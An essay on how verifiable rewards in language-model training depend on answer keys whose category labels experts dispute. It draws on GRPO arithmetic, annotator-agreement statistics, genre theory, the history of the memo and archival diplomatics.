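# Verifiable rewards built on categories that experts dispute

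## Rewards that check an answer against a label

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. The model answers the same question several times, a short program checks each answer, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. *Tulu 3* applied the method to mathematics problems and to instructions that a program can test, such as a length limit. Earlier assistants learned from a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good an answer is. RLVR replaces that network with a fixed rule that gives a set reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise.

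For mathematics, the rule usually compares the model's answer with an answer key, a stored list of correct results. A developer can also store labels such as "memo", "news article" or "policy violation" and reward the model for producing the same label. The comparison is still exact, but competent people dispute what belongs under such labels, and the key contains whichever judgement somebody entered.

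### One press release, eight answers

A model might have to classify a scanned press release in which a cigarette company announces a new product. Its fixed list of categories includes news article, advertisement and presentation, but not press release. The page could count as a news article, because it has the headline and paragraphs of a news story and newspapers sometimes print such texts almost unchanged. It could also count as an advertisement, because the company wrote it to sell something, or as a presentation, because it is a prepared statement to an audience, much like the text of a speech.

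Real collections contain this problem. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a standard test set of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories. They found some press releases filed under news article and more under presentation. They do not report any filed under advertisement, though someone who sorts documents by purpose could defend that label.

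The model being trained, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each input. In one training step on this page, the training program draws several outputs, called rollouts, from the policy. Suppose it draws eight, of which five answer "presentation", two answer "news article" and one answers "advertisement". The answer key labels the page "news article". An exact-match reward gives 1 to a rollout whose category matches the key's label and 0 to any other, so two rollouts get 1 and six get 0, a pass rate of 25%.

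Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common rule for turning these rewards into a change in the model. It assigns each rollout i in a group of G an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each "news article" rollout gets +1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58.

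Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that under this formula, when k of G rollouts earn the reward, the update is the average difference between rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. That factor is largest when half the group passes and zero when all rollouts pass or all fail, so the model learns nothing from eight rollouts that all answer "presentation", whichever label is in the key. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, they put the share of groups with no update at 44% for groups of eight.

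GRPO and automatic checks were introduced separately and combined a little later. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a learned reward model, while *Tulu 3* used a checker with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the combination popular.

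GRPO receives a list of ones and zeros and, as Bay and Yearick put it, "does not decide truth by itself." If the key's entry for the press release changes to "presentation" and the eight rollouts stay the same, the five "presentation" rollouts get +0.77 and the two "news article" rollouts drop from +1.73 to −1.29.

### What a program can check in a proof, a number and a label

How strongly a reward of 1 supports an answer depends on what the program checked. The support is strongest for formal proofs. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small core program called the kernel verifies each step of a proof without using a stored answer. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions.

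Even so, a person has to write the theorem down. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes how a translator can drop a hypothesis, or write natural numbers where the problem uses integers, so that the kernel certifies a valid proof of a different claim. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a project in which researchers wrote Lean code with an AI assistant. To catch such errors, they reviewed the formal statements themselves and compared them with the original results, but they could leave checking the proofs to the kernel.

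To grade a numerical answer, the checker extracts the final number from the model's text, standardizes the notation and compares the result with the stored correct answer. Each step can fail. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave four widely used checkers rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the correct one, and collected 307,420 verdicts. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. One reference checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the true value was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance grew with the size of the number.

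The key can be wrong too. *KisMATH* (2025) drew 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and examined the cases where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the key. It corrected 11 wrong answers and threw out 9 ambiguous questions. The wrong answers could be corrected because the right ones don't depend on the key, and anyone can find them by redoing the sum. The ambiguous questions had no single right answer to check the key against.

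A program checks a category label the same way it checks a number, by comparing the model's output with a stored value. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues trained models at Meta to decide whether a post breaks the company's moderation rules. Part of the reward depends on whether the model's yes-or-no answer matches the stored label, and they call this part "fully verifiable". They also write that many safety definitions "do not admit verifiable ground-truth rewards", and that moderation has no equivalent of the compiler that tests a program. These statements are compatible if the first is about the comparison and the second is about the label. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), Tu, Wu and colleagues similarly define RLVR by its "automatically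 checkable" signals, which doesn't specify where the answer key came from. *BLM-Guard* (2026), a system for moderating advertisements, also rewards the model for naming the labelled scene and type of violation.

A reward of 1 for "news article" shows only that the output matches the stored label. The program relies entirely on whoever stored that label to have classified the page correctly, so the reward is only as reliable as the label.

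At Meta, a label may carry a good deal of authority. Liu and colleagues describe how the people who write the moderation rules first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. Because the rules belong to the company, a rule-writer's judgment of what breaks them is close to a definition. Labels from newly trained reviewers carry less authority and often need several rounds of correction. No one has comparable authority over what counts as a news article. RVL-CDIP was published without definitions of its categories, and Larson and Leach found no record of who assigned the original labels, though the available evidence points to staff at the library that hosted the documents.

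OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a training service that the company is winding down, advises customers to check first whether qualified experts, working independently with the same information, arrive at the same answers. If two careful people often disagree, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, "the task is too fuzzy", and the customer should rewrite or split it until the experts agree. That advice is sound when the instructions were vague. But when the task is to sort a press release into a closed list of categories, rewriting it means that somebody picks a rule, and the experts then agree because they follow it.

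### Measuring agreement

The test also needs a measure of agreement. The plain share of items on which two people give the same label is a poor one, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, compares two annotators:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement. The expected share, pₑ, is what chance would produce if each annotator kept their own proportions of categories but handed the labels out blindly. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Suppose two annotators sort 100 press releases, and for simplicity use only two categories:

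| | B: news article | B: presentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: news article | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: presentation | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 pages, so pₒ is 0.70. Both would choose "news article" by chance on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the pages and "presentation" on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is therefore 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

The correction for chance lowers kappa more when one category dominates. If each annotator filed 80 of the 100 pages as news articles and they still agreed on 70, we would expect 68 agreements by chance alone (0.64 + 0.04), and kappa would fall to about 0.06. Fleiss's kappa works for more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, which is calculated from disagreement instead of agreement, also handles missing labels and can treat some disagreements as worse than others.

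Raw agreement can be much higher than agreement corrected for chance. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), three raters judged whether a claim mentioned only the names and numbers in an accompanying box of evidence, which is a very mechanical question. Pairs of raters agreed on 74% of the items on average, yet Fleiss's kappa was 0.48, and Cohen's kappa for individual pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.70. The sample had only 25 items, so the exact values deserve little weight.

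In the RVL-CDIP audit, Larson and Leach measured a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 on 1,500 pages, which counts as substantial agreement under a widely used convention. The pages came from five categories that did not include news article or presentation, so the figure doesn't show how well annotators would agree on press releases. The annotators also worked from written criteria, so the kappa partly measures how consistently they applied those criteria, but not whether the criteria were right.

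### A slip, an unclear page and a dispute about the category

Kappa counts disagreements regardless of their cause. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) names three causes: simple mistakes, ambiguous items and divergent interpretations.

Their example of a mistake is an annotator who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true in one session and false in another because they are tired or distracted. The annotator knows the answer and will usually give it if asked again.

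An item is unclear when the evidence for its label is poor. For example, some of the scanned file folders in RVL-CDIP look just like blank pages. Two annotators who agree on what a file folder is can still guess differently about such a scan, and a cleaner scan would settle their disagreement.

Neither remedy works on the press release. The page is legible, and both annotators are rested and would each repeat their own answer tomorrow. They agree on what the page says but disagree about what "news article" covers, because one sorts by form and the other by purpose. Larson and Leach had the same problem with scanned checks, which appear under both budget and invoice. Checks made up 8.8% of the budget pages they reviewed and 3.8% of the invoice pages, so their criteria assign checks to budget. The rule usefully makes the labels consistent, but a collection with the proportions reversed would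 have produced the opposite rule for the same kind of document.

The three causes are harder to separate in data than in examples. Chew and colleagues split the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, a stable tendency of the annotator, and noise that varies from one session to the next. A considered view about press releases would show up as a stable tendency, but so would ignorance. In their illustration, an annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures. A stable tendency therefore does not by itself show that an annotator has a defensible view, so a disputed category here means one whose boundaries or definition *competent* experts disagree about after careful examination. For such cases, Chew and colleagues offer a second version of their model, in which each annotator may have their own true label, and a way to assess which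 version better fits a given task.

The cause of a disputed label matters for training because careless mistakes vary from page to page, while an annotator's settled view shifts the answer key in the same direction on every similar page. Suppose one office filed all its press releases as presentations, and a model trained on that office's key does the same and earns a high pass rate. The model may have learned an annotator idiosyncrasy, a regular habit of one person, team or institution that other competent annotators do not share. Or it may have learned the shared concept, the part of a category's use that holds across competent annotators and sources of data, and added the office's treatment of press releases as a local exception. The habit and the shared concept give the same answer, and so earn the same reward, on the many pages that everyone files alike. On pages like the press releases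 they give different answers, and an exact-match reward marks only the habit's answer correct.

The central question is therefore whether training on such labels teaches the model the annotator's habits or the concept that annotators share. This question presupposes that there is a shared concept behind a term like "news article", which not all genre researchers accept.

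## Why scholars disagree about genres

Genres are kinds of text, such as the memo, the news article or the recipe, and researchers disagree about what puts a text in one genre rather than another. In *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification of Documents*, Kuzman, Rupnik and Ljubešić (2022) found no common definition of genre among the people who build datasets of labelled genres. Most teams draw up their own lists, which range from seven categories to almost 300. Classifiers trained on one team's categories do poorly on another team's collection.

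Some of the variation comes only from how finely a team wants to sort. The rest comes from different ideas about what makes a label correct, which lead to different labels for the cigarette company's press release.

### What would make a label correct

The simplest account defines a genre by a list of visible features. MIT OpenCourseWare gives students such a list for the memo. A memo has a heading with the date, recipient, sender and subject. It has no salutation or complimentary closing, and it is short and direct. An annotator who follows such a list can justify every label, and a colleague can check the justification against the document.

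A press release would pass an ordinary checklist for news articles but fail one that also excluded pages with a press officer's telephone number. The result depends on which rules the checklist's writer chose, and examining the page more closely won't show whether the telephone rule should be included.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that everyday words can be defined by a list of features shared by everything they describe. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he used the word "game" as an example. Many games have a winner, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it is playing a game without one. Chess takes skill, but some dice games don't. Wittgenstein found no feature common to all games, only overlapping similarities, which he compared to the resemblances among members of a family.

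In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested this idea in experiments. She asked people to rate how good an example of a category various things were, and they rated some members much higher than others. A robin is a very good example of a bird, and a penguin is a poor one. With Carolyn Mervis, Rosch found that the best examples, or prototypes, share the most features with other members of their category and the fewest with members of neighbouring categories.

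An annotator who thinks in prototypes compares the press release with clear cases. It resembles a typical news article in layout and timing, but no reporter wrote it. It resembles a typical advertisement because the seller wrote it to promote a product, but it may have no slogan or picture. It is a mediocre example of both, so two annotators who weigh layout and authorship differently can label it differently without either being wrong. The answer key allows only one label, so it can't show how well the press release fits each genre.

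A poor example of a category can still be a full member of it. Penguins are atypical birds, but a zoologist can show from their ancestry that they are birds. News articles have no equivalent of ancestry to settle whether a text that is fairly similar to typical news articles is one.

In her 1984 article "Genre as Social Action", the rhetoric scholar Carolyn Miller rejected classifying genres by their features. She told NC State (2014), her university, that she had wanted to move away from content and structure and "toward a definition based on action". In *Genre as Social Action (1984), Revisited 30 Years Later (2014)*, she restates her view that a genre is a typified response to a recurring situation. People keep meeting the same kind of situation, develop a usual way of dealing with it in words, and come to recognise that response when they see it.

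Companies regularly want newspapers to cover their announcements, and newspapers regularly need material. Both sides recognise the press release as the usual response to this situation, so Miller's definition would make it a genre of its own, and the labels "news article", "advertisement" and "presentation" would all be wrong. The same text could also change genre under this definition. If a newspaper prints the release unchanged, its readers take it as news, so the clipping and the company's file copy could need different labels, even though a model that sees only the text could not tell them apart.

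Miller arrived at this theory by studying documents that already had an official label. An American law of 1969 required federal agencies to write an Environmental Impact Statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. By 1975 there were about 10,000 of these statements, all with the same title and legal function. Miller nevertheless concluded that they were not a genre, because their scientific, legal and administrative parts conflicted and their various readers wanted different things from them. By the end of 1977, opponents had filed 938 lawsuits against agencies under the law. Annotators could have labelled these documents almost without error, because the name is on the cover. Annotators can therefore agree closely on a label even when an expert has carefully concluded that it doesn't name a genre.

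Miller also holds that genres form an open and changing class and "do not constitute a neat, mutually exclusive taxonomy". A classification task with a fixed list and one label per page treats genres as closed and mutually exclusive. The theory and the task conflict partly because they have different aims. *The Genre Function* describes how scholars in this tradition stopped using genres mainly to sort texts and began using them to explain how people recognise situations and act in them, so it would be a little unfair to fault their theory for sorting texts badly.

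Miller does not deny that people share genre concepts, but in her account the people who recognise a genre are those who use it, rather than those who study it. The shared concept of a "press release" would then belong to press officers and journalists of a certain period, and an annotator who reads a scan of the page decades later may not have it.

JoAnne Yates and Wanda Orlikowski, who study communication in organisations, adopted Miller's idea but kept form in the definition. Their *Genres of Organizational Communication* (1992) defines a genre as a typified action, with similar substance and form, taken in response to a recurring situation. *Explicit and Implicit Structuring of Genres* (Yates, Orlikowski and Okamura, 1995) adds that a community may recognise a genre by its purpose, its form or both. People recognise a memo mainly by its form and a proposal mainly by its purpose. Employees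 often write proposals as memos, so one document can belong to both genres, and an answer key with a single label has to leave one of them out.

Yates and colleagues use "purpose" to mean the purpose a community recognises, not the writer's private motive. This also weakens the case for filing the press release under advertisement. The cigarette company's motive is to sell cigarettes, but the purpose journalists recognise is closer to giving the press a prepared statement. That may be why someone at the tobacco archive thought of "presentation".

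### How the memo separated from the letter

The boundary between two genres can also move while people are using them. Yates (1989), in *The Emergence of the Memo as a Managerial Genre*, traced the memo through American business records of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, including those of the chemical company du Pont. She concluded that it developed out of the business letter because managers had new theories about how to run a company and offices had new machines.

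News-Aegis' *James Comey’s memo has shaken a presidency* (2017), an article about Yates's research, describes the steps. Before the 1880s, most manufacturing firms were small and used formal letters for the little they needed to write down. As companies grew, managers who believed in "systematic management" wanted to rely on written records rather than employees' memories. Typewriters and carbon paper made copies cheap. Vertical files, shown at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, let clerks keep all the papers on one subject in one folder. That worked best if each paper dealt with one subject, so companies told employees to write that way and put the subject at the top.

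In 1912 a commission under President Taft advised federal departments to drop the salutation and the complimentary close from letters between their own offices, to save paper and money. Students now learn to recognize a memo partly by the absence of both. By that standard, a 1911 office note that opens with "Dear Sir" is a letter and a 1913 note that does the same job without those words is a memo, though the writers may have thought of both as ordinary correspondence.

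Bazerman (2000), in *Letters and the Social Grounding of Differentiated Genres*, describes a case where personal letters gave way to a printed form in about two weeks. In 1884 Alfred Tate travelled through Michigan and Canada to look for places where Thomas Edison's company could build power stations. For the first ten days he reported to one of Edison's partners in personal letters that mixed business with private remarks, often on hotel stationery. Then he began to use a printed company form with set spaces for the contract details and a small space for comments. The writer, the recipient and the errand stayed the same, but his reports became shorter and narrower, and they were now meant for a company file. Bazerman describes the business letter branching into memos, printed forms, reports and circulars in this way.

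Yates found that memos appeared long before teaching materials recognised them. According to MEL Magazine's *When Did We Stop Getting the Memo?*, which summarises her study, respected American textbooks recognised the memo as a standard form only in the 1920s, and the title "memorandum" became usual even later. For some decades, then, an annotator using the best reference books of the day would have had no category for a common kind of office document.

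Scholars also draw different conclusions from this history. *Composition Without Rhetoric* (2005), a blog post, quotes the literary scholar John Guillory, who relies on Yates for the facts but denies that the memo evolved from the business letter and calls it "a new genre of writing". Business letters belonged to the old art of persuasion. Guillory argues that the memo's inventors deliberately gave up that art, which makes the memo a different kind of writing even when it persuades. In Yates's own summary, the memo developed from the letter. The two can agree on the facts about every document in the du Pont files and still disagree about how to classify those that fall between letter and memo. If the memo grew gradually out of the letter, we should expect such documents, and either label is defensible. If it began with a break, each of them should have a right label, and an annotator would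 look for it in the tone of the writing as well as the heading.

Email blurred the boundary again by putting the heading, once the memo's most distinctive feature, on every message. According to a textbook chapter from Texas A&M, the To, From and Subject lines of an email copy the heading of a memo, but not all emails are memos.

In *Constituting Genre Repertoires*, Yates, Orlikowski and Okamura (1995) studied how people adjusted to such a change at a Japanese manufacturer, where a product development group of about 150 people began using an electronic message board in 1989. They identified five genres on the boards of two teams. These included the "paper memo", which followed the conventions of memos on paper, and the "electronic memo", which allowed small liberties such as an informal tag after the signature. Someone else might reasonably have counted these two as one genre. On one board,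 9% of the messages fitted none of the five genres, and on the other, 27% fitted none.

Collections that span several decades, such as the tobacco documents, contain pages from different stages of this history. The tobacco documents have separate labels for letter and memo, and any single rule for telling the two apart will work better for some years than others.

### How often annotators agree

Kuzman and colleagues measured how much such difficulties matter in practice. They built GINCO, a collection of Slovenian web pages. Two doctoral students in computational linguistics, one of whom had written the scheme, sorted 1,002 texts into 24 categories. They could give each text up to three labels, listing the most prevalent genre first. The researchers calculated agreement from the labels the students chose before discussing any hard cases.

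Both students had a linguistic background and detailed guidelines with examples. They gave the same main label to 73% of the texts. On 19% they agreed in part, meaning one student's main label was the other's second choice, or both main labels belonged to the same broad group, such as promotion. On the other 8% they didn't agree at all. An exact-match reward gives nothing for partial agreement, so if one student's main labels were the answer key, the other student would fail on 27% of the texts.

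Kuzman and colleagues also examined the complete disagreements, which made up 8% of the texts, or about 80. In 47% of these cases, the text had features of many genres or of none. In another 32%, it was something new that the guidelines didn't yet cover properly. Most of these disagreements therefore had little to do with carelessness. One of their examples of a text between genres is a product promotion written as a news article, which closely resembles the cigarette company's press release.

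Krippendorff's alpha for the main labels was 0.71. This is close to the raw agreement of 73% because two people choosing from 24 categories seldom agree by chance. Kuzman and colleagues compare this alpha with figures that other researchers reported for two earlier schemes. One, the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), has a few main categories with many subcategories. The other, Functional Text Dimensions, describes texts by their functions.

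| Scheme | Categories | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GINCO | 24 | 0.71 |
| CORE, main categories | 8 | 0.66 |
| CORE, subcategories | 56 | 0.53 |
| Functional Text Dimensions, first study | 18 | above 0.76 |
| Functional Text Dimensions, later study | 9 | 0.50 |

Krippendorff regards 0.67 as the lowest acceptable score for agreement between labellers. GINCO scores above this, but CORE falls just short, even with its eight main categories. Four people labelled each CORE document. Fewer than three agreed on the main category for 31% of the documents, and on the subcategory for 49%. At least ten subcategories were not the majority choice for any document.

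Fine distinctions explain only some of this disagreement. CORE's alpha falls when the number of categories rises from 8 to 56, but GINCO has three times as many categories as CORE's upper level and still scores higher. The two results for Functional Text Dimensions are more worrying. The later study used half the categories, which should have made the task easier, but its alpha was much lower. Agreement evidently depends on the particular annotators and texts as well as the scheme. A small team that meets often can reach a high alpha partly by picking up each other's habits.

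Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, tested whether readers can tell a text's genre from its words alone. They used English texts from 11 kinds of source, such as fiction, interviews, textbooks and academic writing, and treated the source as the correct, or "gold", genre. Twelve annotators labelled extracts, three to each, and none knew that gold labels existed. The majority's choice matched the source for 67.68% of single sentences and 81.11% of five-sentence passages. Agreement among annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.53 for sentences and 0.66 for passages.

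Much of the difficulty came from missing context, which a longer extract can supply. All three annotators labelled the sentence "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from a work of fiction. Their mistake reflects an unclear item rather than a dispute about what fiction is. Other confusions persisted in the longer passages, especially among academic writing, biography and textbooks. Barrett and colleagues suggest that genres lie on a continuum that is hard to divide where neighbouring genres are similar.

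The sentence from the novel also shows that annotators can agree perfectly and still contradict the answer key. The key records where the sentence came from, which the annotators had no way to know. To earn the reward for answering "fiction" on this sentence, a model would have to guess or pick up some trace of the source that has little to do with genre as readers understand it.

In both studies, people agreed far more often than they would by chance. This strongly suggests that they share some concept of these genres, as the previous section assumed, at least for the clearer texts. But an answer key needs a label for every text, including those for which that concept gives no single answer.

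### What better guidelines can settle

Unclear instructions may explain some of the disagreement among annotators, and GINCO offers some support for this. Its designers merged categories that people confused, such as news reports and sports reports, trained the second annotator on typical examples, and gave both students a decision tree. The students reached a higher alpha than CORE's annotators did. The comparison can't show which of these changes helped, and the texts and annotators were different too, but clear instructions probably helped at least a little.

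The guidelines also reflected one position in the dispute about what genres are. They described the typical wording and grammar of each genre and told the students to go by concrete features of the text. CORE and Functional Text Dimensions had deliberately avoided this because their designers wanted to study afterwards how language differs between genres. The findings would be circular if annotators had already used the language to choose the labels. Kuzman and colleagues reply that wording influences experienced readers whatever their instructions, and that using concrete features makes the decisions less subjective.

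Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. GINCO's method is probably better for labeling a large web corpus consistently, but the higher agreement doesn't show that genres should be defined by features. If one team had its annotators classify press releases by layout, and another had them classify by who wrote the text and why, the annotators within each team could agree almost perfectly even though the two teams labeled every press release differently. Neither team's agreement coefficient would show the conflict.

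Researchers can also raise agreement by leaving out what people disagree about. In the study of the Japanese message board, the coders agreed on average 94% of the time about features such as a message's purpose and format. That average covers only the features on which kappa reached at least a moderate level, because Yates and colleagues dropped the rest. They say so openly, and it is a sensible choice in exploratory work.

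Clear rules don't always produce agreement. The administrators of the same message board set up two boards for official announcements, wrote rules for their use, and posted well-organised announcements of their own as models. Project members still disagreed about what counted as official, and the administrators revised the definitions several times. Yates and colleagues report that the administrators replaced both boards with new ones ten months after the system became official. Each new board had a moderator, who posted only messages that he or she judged official enough in purpose and formal enough in style. The problem ended when one person got the power to decide, much as Meta's rule-writers decide what breaks the company's moderation rules.

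Guidelines also go out of date. About a third of the complete disagreements in GINCO involved texts that its guidelines did not cover, and Kuzman and colleagues recommend revising the guidelines, and even the categories, during annotation. Labels from before and after a revision may then follow different rules unless somebody corrects the earlier ones.

Some recent datasets go further and rely mostly on written definitions. *AraGenre 2026* (El-Haj, Ezzini and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to classify Arabic texts into six broad genres and 74 specific ones. ChatGPT drafted the definitions, and the organisers corrected and edited them. The teams received 140 labelled training examples from seven other specific genres. For the 74 genres in the final test, they received only names and definitions, which their systems had to apply to 27,972 texts.

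The definitions don't all use the same idea of genre. "Sudanese song lyrics" combines a form with a dialect, "administrative and secretarial jobs" picks out job advertisements by their subject, and "Twitter posts" names a medium. Miller studied the blog as a genre but later decided, with Dawn Shepherd, that it was a medium in which people practise several genres. She would presumably object to "Twitter posts" for the same reason. A text can also fit more than one definition, as a religious commentary on Twitter would. The organisers themselves write that genre boundaries "remain interpretative".

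The organisers scored the systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each genre. F1 combines the share of a system's labels for a genre that were correct with the share of that genre's texts that the system found. The winning team scored 0.90 on the broad genres but 0.57 on the specific ones, and the average team scored 0.65 and 0.32. El-Haj and colleagues conclude that fine-grained classification remains hard for these systems. It may also be hard for people, but they don't report how well human annotators agreed. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from system errors and how much from texts that competent readers of Arabic would also have filed under another genre.

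## Why archivists disagree about document types

Archivists have to label documents by type whether or not scholars agree about genres. The label helps people find a document again, decide how long to keep it and know what to check if they doubt it is genuine. Archivists have traditionally started from the document itself, using a method called diplomatics, whereas Miller started from the situation that people respond to when they write.

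### From forged charters to office files

Diplomatics is the study of how documents originate, what form they take and how they reach later readers. It grew out of disputes about forgery. In 1675 the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroeck published rules for testing old parchments, applied them to a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I, and wrongly declared it a fake. His mistake threw suspicion on a class of royal charters, most of them in the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. The Benedictine Jean Mabillon answered in 1681 with a treatise that examined the ink, script, wording, seals and other features of about 200 documents. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, dates the discipline from that treatise. A scholar who knew what royal charters of a given century normally contained could notice one that didn't fit.

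Luciana Duranti, an Italian archivist who moved to Canada, wrote six articles between 1989 and 1992 to show North American archivists that the method also works on modern records. The method depends on documents of every date and origin being similar enough to compare with one ideal form. Archivists who have learned what each part of the ideal form is for can work out what a real document did from which parts are present, missing or altered.

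In the fifth article, Duranti (1991) distinguishes physical from intellectual form. Physical form is the document's outward make-up, including the medium, the script, the seals and any notes clerks added. Intellectual form is the internal arrangement, which has three sections. The protocol comes first and gives the persons involved, the place and date, and the subject. The text contains the act, which is what the author does through the document, such as selling a house or appointing an official. The eschatocol comes last and shows who takes responsibility for the document and what makes it valid.

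These parts offer clues to the act. Documents that bring an act about, such as orders, regularly name an addressee, but documents that only prove something, such as certificates, very rarely do. The clerks' notes show the procedure. Clerks added some notes when the document was completed, such as a registration number, some while handling the business, such as "Urgent", and some at filing, such as a classification code. An archivist can often follow a document's path through an office from these notes alone.

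The method alone doesn't produce a tidy list of types. Duranti observes that people name some types after the legal nature of the act, such as permits and contracts, and others after their form, such as letters and minutes. A list that mixes the two will overlap, because a company can grant a permit in a letter. The tobacco test set has this problem, since its categories include "letter", which is a form, "invoice", which is closer to an act, and "file folder", which is a container for other documents.

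### Species, type and series

In 2013 the São Paulo institute that keeps the papers of Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a former president of Brazil, held a seminar on how to name documents. *Dar nome aos documentos* ("Giving Names to Documents") (Camargo, Delmas and colleagues, 2015) contains the seminar's papers and debates.

Brazilian archivists deal with the overlap by separating documentary species from documentary types. A species is a form with recognisable conventions, such as a report, a letter or a receipt. A type is a species together with the function that produced the document, so "speech" is a species and "speech of thanks" is a type. Ana Maria de Almeida Camargo, a historian who helped to organise Cardoso's papers, points out that a speech of thanks remains one whether the archive has a transcript, a sound recording or a film. But a photograph of the president giving the speech is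 not a speech of thanks, and archivists have few names for what it is.

Spanish archivists use "type" a little differently. Mariano García Ruipérez, the director of Toledo's municipal archive, describes a type as a model that many documents follow, identified chiefly by its purpose. In the early nineteenth century a passport was a sheet of paper more than 40 centimetres long. It later became a booklet and now has a chip in the cover, but it is still the same type. A name can also change while the purpose stays the same. Under a law of 1958, citizens addressed the authorities in an *instancia*. Since a law of 1992 they have used a *solicitud*, which has practically the same required contents.

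A series consists of actual documents, usually of one type, that a particular body produced through a continuing activity. "Minute book of council meetings" names a type, and the minute books of Toledo's council form a series. García Ruipérez compares studying types to studying the characteristics of cats, and studying series to studying the prides of lions in the Serengeti. He thinks one good study of a type should serve all of Spain's more than 8,000 municipalities, even though each may file and keep its own series differently.

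### Who or what decides the name

The speakers at the seminar agreed that function matters but disagreed about where to find it. García Ruipérez gives priority to the law, so he thinks archivists should use the name legislators have given a document, even if they could think of a clearer one. For example, he would keep the title "Family Book" for Spain's official register of a household's marriages and births, although that title explains very little. His rule settles many disputes about public records because it lets legislators decide, but it doesn't help much with private papers. For a personal notebook, he would use the owner's title, even if that is "My Secrets", and make up a descriptive one only if the owner left none.

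Applying the rule also requires some research. In a published study, archivists had called a Spanish municipal register the "register of domestic slaughter", a name that could alarm a reader without context. García Ruipérez checked the 1946 order that created the register and found no such title. The order required vets to record the pigs that families killed for their own consumption, so he proposed a longer name that mentions the pigs.

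Bruno Delmas, who taught archivists in Dakar and later in Paris, classifies documents by the action they make possible. He notes that people name documents after their legal nature (a law), their function (an account), how someone made them (a photograph), their form (a list) or how they travelled (a telegram). By his standard, "telegram" is a poor name because it describes only the transmission. "Telegraphic order" and "telegraphic reply" are better because they also describe what the sender did.

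Delmas came to this view because his problem differed from Mabillon's. When he began teaching in Dakar in 1973, his students had to sort the recent files of the Senegalese presidency. They couldn't tell originals from copies or decide which copies to keep. Few of these papers were forgeries, but there were far too many of them. His *Manifesto for a Contemporary Diplomatics* (1996) presents diplomatics partly as a way to reduce the uncertainty that so many sources create.

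Camargo looks at why a document is in a particular archive. Cardoso's papers include an 1809 land grant in which the United States gave Lieutenant James Barnett two 100-acre lots for his military service. Thomas Jefferson signed it as president and James Madison as secretary of state. Someone later framed it with portraits of both men, and in 1996 the governor of Amazonas gave it to Cardoso as a present. Camargo's team catalogued it as an "autograph", a term they use for documents that an archive holds because of who signed them.

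Camargo agrees that the document never stopped being a land grant. "Land grant" would have been the obvious label for Barnett's family, who needed the document to prove that they owned the land. "Autograph" is a good label in Cardoso's archive, where nobody needs proof of the Barnetts' title. The text alone doesn't determine the label, just as it doesn't for a press release that a newspaper has reprinted.

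Even a clear principle leaves some choices open. Cardoso's papers include a 1986 World Cup fixture card on which his Senate campaign printed an advertisement. Camargo describes it as two documents in one, a fixture list and an election leaflet. Her team chose "leaflet", a decision she calls pragmatic.

Some Spanish archivists have doubted that the type deserves so much attention. Carmela Pescador del Hoyo regarded it as secondary information. According to García Ruipérez, she wrote in 1986 that everyone more or less knows what a will or a deed of sale is, but that an archivist who doesn't know a document's type should leave it out. José Ramón Cruz Mundet thought it unscientific to begin a description with the type. But Antonia Heredia considered the type indispensable because it condenses most of what identifies a document. The international standard for archival description, ISAD(G), is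 closer to Heredia's view, since it suggests including the type in a document's title. Pescador's caution still seems sensible for documents that are hard to classify.

### Joining diplomatics to genre theory

Archivists paid little attention to genre theory for a long time. Oliver and Duff (2012) suggest in *Genre studies and archives*, their introduction to a special issue of *Archival Science*, that the word "genre" may remind an archivist of "those ill-conceived lists of document types" that keep growing as people add ambiguous entries. They also summarise an article by Fiorella Foscarini, who argues that archivists should accept genre theory as a complement to diplomatics and explores what diplomatics could contribute to genre theory.

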